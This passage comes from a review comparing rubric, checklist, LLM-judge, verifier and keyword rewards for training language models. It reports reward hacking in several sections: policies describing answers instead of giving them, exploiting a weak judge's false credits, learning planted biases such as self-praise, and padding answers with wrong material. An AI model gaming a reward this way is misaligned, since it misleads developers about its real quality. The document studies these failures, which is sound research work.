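The best rubrics added 12 points to the score from an unguided judge. But showing the judge a reference answer alone gained 7.8 points, and rubrics written without a reference answer gained only 0.3 more than that. The paper's claim that even its weakest rubric method significantly beat the reference answer is therefore hard to accept. The model's rubrics did about as well as the physicians', which matters because few developers could pay physicians to write thousands of rubrics.

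A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question. This is evidence against the idea that a developer can write one set of quality criteria and reuse it everywhere.

In the main experiments, rubrics beat an unguided judge by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. The GPQA-Diamond result is more independent evidence because that benchmark has correct answers, whereas on HealthBench GPT-4o-mini used a rubric both to supply the training reward and to grade the results. None of the baselines used a preference reward model, so the study doesn't show that rubrics can replace one.

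### Rubrics against preference reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared checklists with reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took 130,000 instructions that users had sent to chatbots. For each instruction, they gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct several responses of varying quality and used it to list the ways a response could fail and turn these into weighted yes/no questions. They then used the same model to score two responses from the policy on every question. Where a program could check an item, such as whether a word appears, they averaged the program's result with the model's score.

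They used these scores to choose the better response in each pair, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses without a reinforcement learning loop. In other runs, a reward model or a judge without a checklist chose the better response. IFEval, FollowBench and InFoBench test whether a model obeys detailed constraints, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general requests.

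| What chose the better response | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model, 8B | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge with a checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

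The checklist was the only method that didn't lower any of these scores. But the results don't fully support the paper's title, because the Skywork reward model did better on both tests of general requests, by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. Part of the checklist's lead also came from programs. Without them, its FollowBench score was 73.8.

Checklists were much worse at judging safety. On the safety part of the first RewardBench, they picked the better response 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. This is probably because a checklist drawn from a request describes how to fulfil it, so a checklist for a dangerous request rewards a response that helps. Viswanathan and colleagues say their method isn't meant to replace safety training.

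They also saw signs of reward hacking in early runs, when the policy sometimes described the response it would give instead of giving it. They fixed this by adding to every checklist a criterion that required a direct answer. Grading was also slow, taking 92 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. Using fewer samples per question cut this time by more than half but lowered quality somewhat.

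DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so the policy has little chance to find a judge's weaknesses. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2026) compares a reward model with a rubric judge under GRPO, where the policy keeps writing new responses. The Qwen2.5-7B base model was trained on 10,000 open-ended prompts, with rewards from either Skywork-Reward-V2 or GPT-4o-mini with rubrics. The policy trained with the reward model scored 1.2 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.8 higher on Arena-Hard, while the one trained with the rubric judge scored 0.7 higher on IFEval and 0.5 higher on FollowBench. These gaps are small enough to be chance, but they are in the same direction as the checklist results. When the policy had 3 billion parameters, the reward model led by 3.2 points on Arena-Hard and the rubric judge by 2.6 on IFEval.

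### RLLM: a language model as the reward model

*RLLM*, by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, replaces the scalar reward model with a language model that reasons before it scores, and proposes this as a single method for easy-to-check problems, hard-to-check ones and open-ended requests.

For math, they first train the judge. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, writes 16 responses to each problem, and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labels them correct or incorrect. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then learns by GRPO to predict the labels, earning a reward of 1 for each match. Without a reference answer, its accuracy rose from 70% to 81% after this training. Finally, the policy trains on the judge's scores.

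The table shows average accuracy on five math contests after training on 3,000 hard-to-check problems. The policy scored 35.2 before training.

| What scored the responses | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | – | 35.7 |
| general-verifier | – | 37.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 36.0 | – |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 36.1 | – |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.9 | 41.2 |
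| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge | 43.4 | 43.2 |

The trained judge did as well without reference answers as with them, which suggests that a strong enough judge can train a policy this small without an answer key. Its advantage over rules was much smaller on easy-to-check problems, where it scored 40.9 with reference answers, compared with 39.6 for Math-Verify.

The comparison with scalar reward models is uneven because the judge was about four times as large, but size can't fully explain the difference. Qwen3-1.7B reached 38.8 when it judged its own responses, more than either scalar model, while the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 35.7 as a judge. The judge's ability to reason about math seems to matter more than its size.

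For open-ended requests, Whitehouse and colleagues prompted Qwen3-1.7B, with no training as a judge, to compare its own responses in pairs and score each from 0 to 10. The policy trained on these scores reached 43.9 on AlpacaEval 2, against 43.0 with Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard it scored 14.7, against 8.4 with Skywork and 15.8 with another scalar model, Athene-RM-8B. A prompted judge can therefore match a preference reward model here, but it takes more compute. Comparing eight responses with one another in both orders takes 56 judgments, while a reward model needs eight scores.

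The method has two requirements that limit its use. Training the judge helps only if the judge is clearly more capable than the policy; training the 1.7-billion-parameter judge raised its accuracy by only 0.3 points. The judge must also be trained on the policy's own responses. Judges trained on another model's responses got better at judging those responses but didn't produce better policies. A developer training the strongest model available may have no better model to provide the labels.

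### Judges that credit unmet criteria

The strongest evidence against rubrics comes from Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, where Gunjal and most of her co-authors also worked. Several people worked on both papers. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways a policy can raise its rubric score without improving: the judge may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that is incomplete.

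To measure judge errors, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models marked the same responses against the same rubrics, but its marks did not affect training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on about 8% of each.

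Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, most of the apparent progress late in training was therefore not real. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the judge's reward kept rising. With the strong judge, HealthBench kept improving to the end. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o-mini in the same way. Gunjal et al. and Jiang et al. also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so their rubric results might have been better with a stronger one.

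Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. Suppose a criterion requires a card to express sympathy and offer specific help. A judge might accept a card that only expresses sympathy, because it meets half of the criterion. It might read an offer of help into "I'm thinking of you", or accept "Let me know if you need anything" as specific. Each of these three kinds of mistake made up roughly a third of the false credits.

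Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel of frontier models. They sampled responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely the policy was to write those responses with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, which the training reward doesn't indicate.

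### Rubrics that leave things out

A better judge doesn't help with a fault that no criterion mentions. Suppose a card reads, "Dear Maria, I'm so sorry about your father's death. I can cover your shifts. Did you finish the March report?" It meets every positive criterion in the earlier rubric and avoids the one listed fault, so it earns 1.00. Most people would rather receive the formal card, which earns 0.75, but a judge that applies every criterion correctly and ranks the cards by the rubric has to put it second.

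Mahmoud and colleagues found the same reversal after training on medical questions with the strong judge. The three frontier models chose the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the initial policy's answer on 78.4% when they compared answers without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

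The weighting of the rubrics may explain why the policy's answers became longer and contained more false claims. Criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check whether claims are true or that unwanted material is absent carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that responses satisfied rose by 14.9 percentage points for the first kind and fell by 2.0 for the second. Multiplied by the weights, these changes added about 13.4 points to the reward and subtracted about 0.2. The policy therefore had an incentive to add material even if some of it was wrong or irrelevant.

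This evidence is correlational, since the team didn't retrain with rebalanced rubrics. Each setting also had only one training run. The judges that worked without a rubric were also language models, but language models often favour longer answers when they judge text, so a bias towards length can't explain why these judges preferred the shorter ones.

The result also casts doubt on some of the evidence for rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something carry 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench too, so a policy can raise its HealthBench score by writing longer answers that cover more points. Some of the gain Gunjal and colleagues reported may have come from this.

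A stronger judge reduced the loss in overall quality but didn't eliminate it. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B cut the loss from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when the policy begins to exploit them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which both are known. One judge scores each response against the rubric, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds a chosen feature. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific format. The researchers record the two parts of the reward separately, so they can see when the total rises while the rubric score stalls or falls.

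They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. The timing depended on whether the feature tended to appear in successful responses. On instruction-following data, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful responses, and the policy was exploiting them by step 116. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful responses as in others, and the policy didn't start exploiting it until step 478. Egashira and colleagues saw a similar effect with planted triggers in arithmetic.

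Training with an unbiased judge raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the judge gave a bonus for self-praise, the policy exploited it and the score fell to 36.1. This problem could have gone unnoticed on a general benchmark such as Arena-Hard, where the policy that learned to praise itself on instruction-following data scored 10.5 and the policy trained with the unbiased judge scored 8.5. Because the bonus was large and deliberate, the test shows how a policy finds a judge's bias but doesn't measure how often this happens with ordinary judges.

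### Rewards built from reference texts

Two other methods use reference texts, which may leave the scorer less room for error. Su and colleagues applied one of them, model-based verification, to exam questions in many subjects. They trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on 160,000 judgments by a model ten times larger. The verifier compares the last step of a response with an expert's answer, and the reward can be its confidence in the verdict instead of 1 or 0. In one comparison on these questions, a policy trained with the graded rewards scored 31.2%, while one trained with rule-based rewards scored 24.2%.

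The verifier's advantage over rules grew with more data. As the training set increased from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy on the multi-subject test rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier and fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with rules. But each question still needs an expert's answer.

Jiang and colleagues extend the idea to open-ended text. Their training data include three reference responses per prompt. GPT-4o-mini picks out the points a response should cover and the keywords for each point, which together make up about 15% of the reference. It also writes short programs to check style, such as length and formatting. During training, a program compares the keywords in the policy's response with those in the references and averages the result with the style score.

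Suppose the keywords from a reference card are "sorry", "father" and "shifts". The score is the length of the longest run of these keywords that appears in the same order in the response, divided by three, so "I'm sorry about your father" scores 2/3. A card that says "My condolences on your dad's passing; let me bring you dinner" scores zero for content, although it may be just as kind. Using three references reduces this problem, because the program takes the best match for each point.

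The method beat both the reward model and the rubric judge in the GRPO experiments with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the reference responses | 30.0 | 53.2 | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Preference reward model | 32.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 | 49.0 |
| Judge with a rubric | 31.6 | 52.7 | 43.9 | 49.5 |
| Keywords and style checks | 33.6 | 54.9 | 47.8 | 54.6 |

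The keyword method beat the reward model by about 5 points on the two instruction-following tests and about 1 point on the two chat tests. It added less than 1% to the computation of a run with random rewards. However, it used references that the reward model did not have. GPT-4o-mini wrote those references, so the method mostly teaches the policy to cover what GPT-4o-mini would cover. It needs good responses before training starts and can offer little guidance on how to write better ones.

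### Has the reward model gone or changed form?

Of these methods, only Jiang and colleagues' removes the learned scorer from the training loop, though a language model still chose the keywords and wrote the checks.

| Method | What scores responses in training | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | A prompted language model | Criteria for each prompt, preferably based on a reference answer |
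| RLLM | A language model, trained to judge for math | For a trained judge, labels from a stronger model on the policy's own responses |
| Model-based verifier | A language model trained to match answers | An expert's answer to each question |
| Keywords and style checks | A program | Good responses to each prompt |

Rubrics and RLLM replace reward models if the term means a network trained on human comparisons to output one number. If it means any learned model that scores a response without a reference answer, a judge with a rubric is itself a reward model. The literature uses both meanings. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) allow the component that scores each criterion to be an LLM judge, a verifier or a reward model. Whitehouse and colleagues call their judge a reward model, as DeepSeek does in DeepSeek-V4.

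The broader meaning is more useful for predicting what will go wrong, because a policy can exploit a judge that uses a rubric much as it exploits a preference reward model. The rubric makes the fault easier for a developer to find, since it breaks the score down by criterion, while a reward model gives only a single score. Mahmoud and colleagues could count the criteria the judge had wrongly credited and see that most of the weight rewarded adding material.

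Rubrics can still depend on preference comparisons. Shan and Shao's EvoLM uses preference pairs to improve its rubrics rather than to train the weights of a reward model. It checks whether the rubrics lead a fixed judge to score the preferred response in a pair above the rejected one.

### What human comparisons still add

A written rubric is better when the judgment depends on expert knowledge. For the bicarbonate question, a physician can write down the safe dose once.

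Human comparisons, by contrast, cover the whole response, including faults that nobody thought to list, such as the question about the March report. Rubric writers can add a criterion after they see a fault, but a policy in training keeps producing new faults.

Comparisons also show how people trade one quality against another. The rubric for Maria's card weights practical help three times as heavily as brevity, and nothing supports that ratio. People's choices between many pairs of warm but long cards and short but cold ones would provide an estimate. Weights that a model assigns may add little. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the HealthBench score was 38.8%, compared with 37.2% when the labels were included.

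Developers also need comparisons to test a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had judges compare whole answers without the rubric, and would not otherwise have discovered that their rubrics rewarded worse answers. The judges were language models that the team had checked against human experts only on individual criteria, so it is unclear how often people would have made the same choices.
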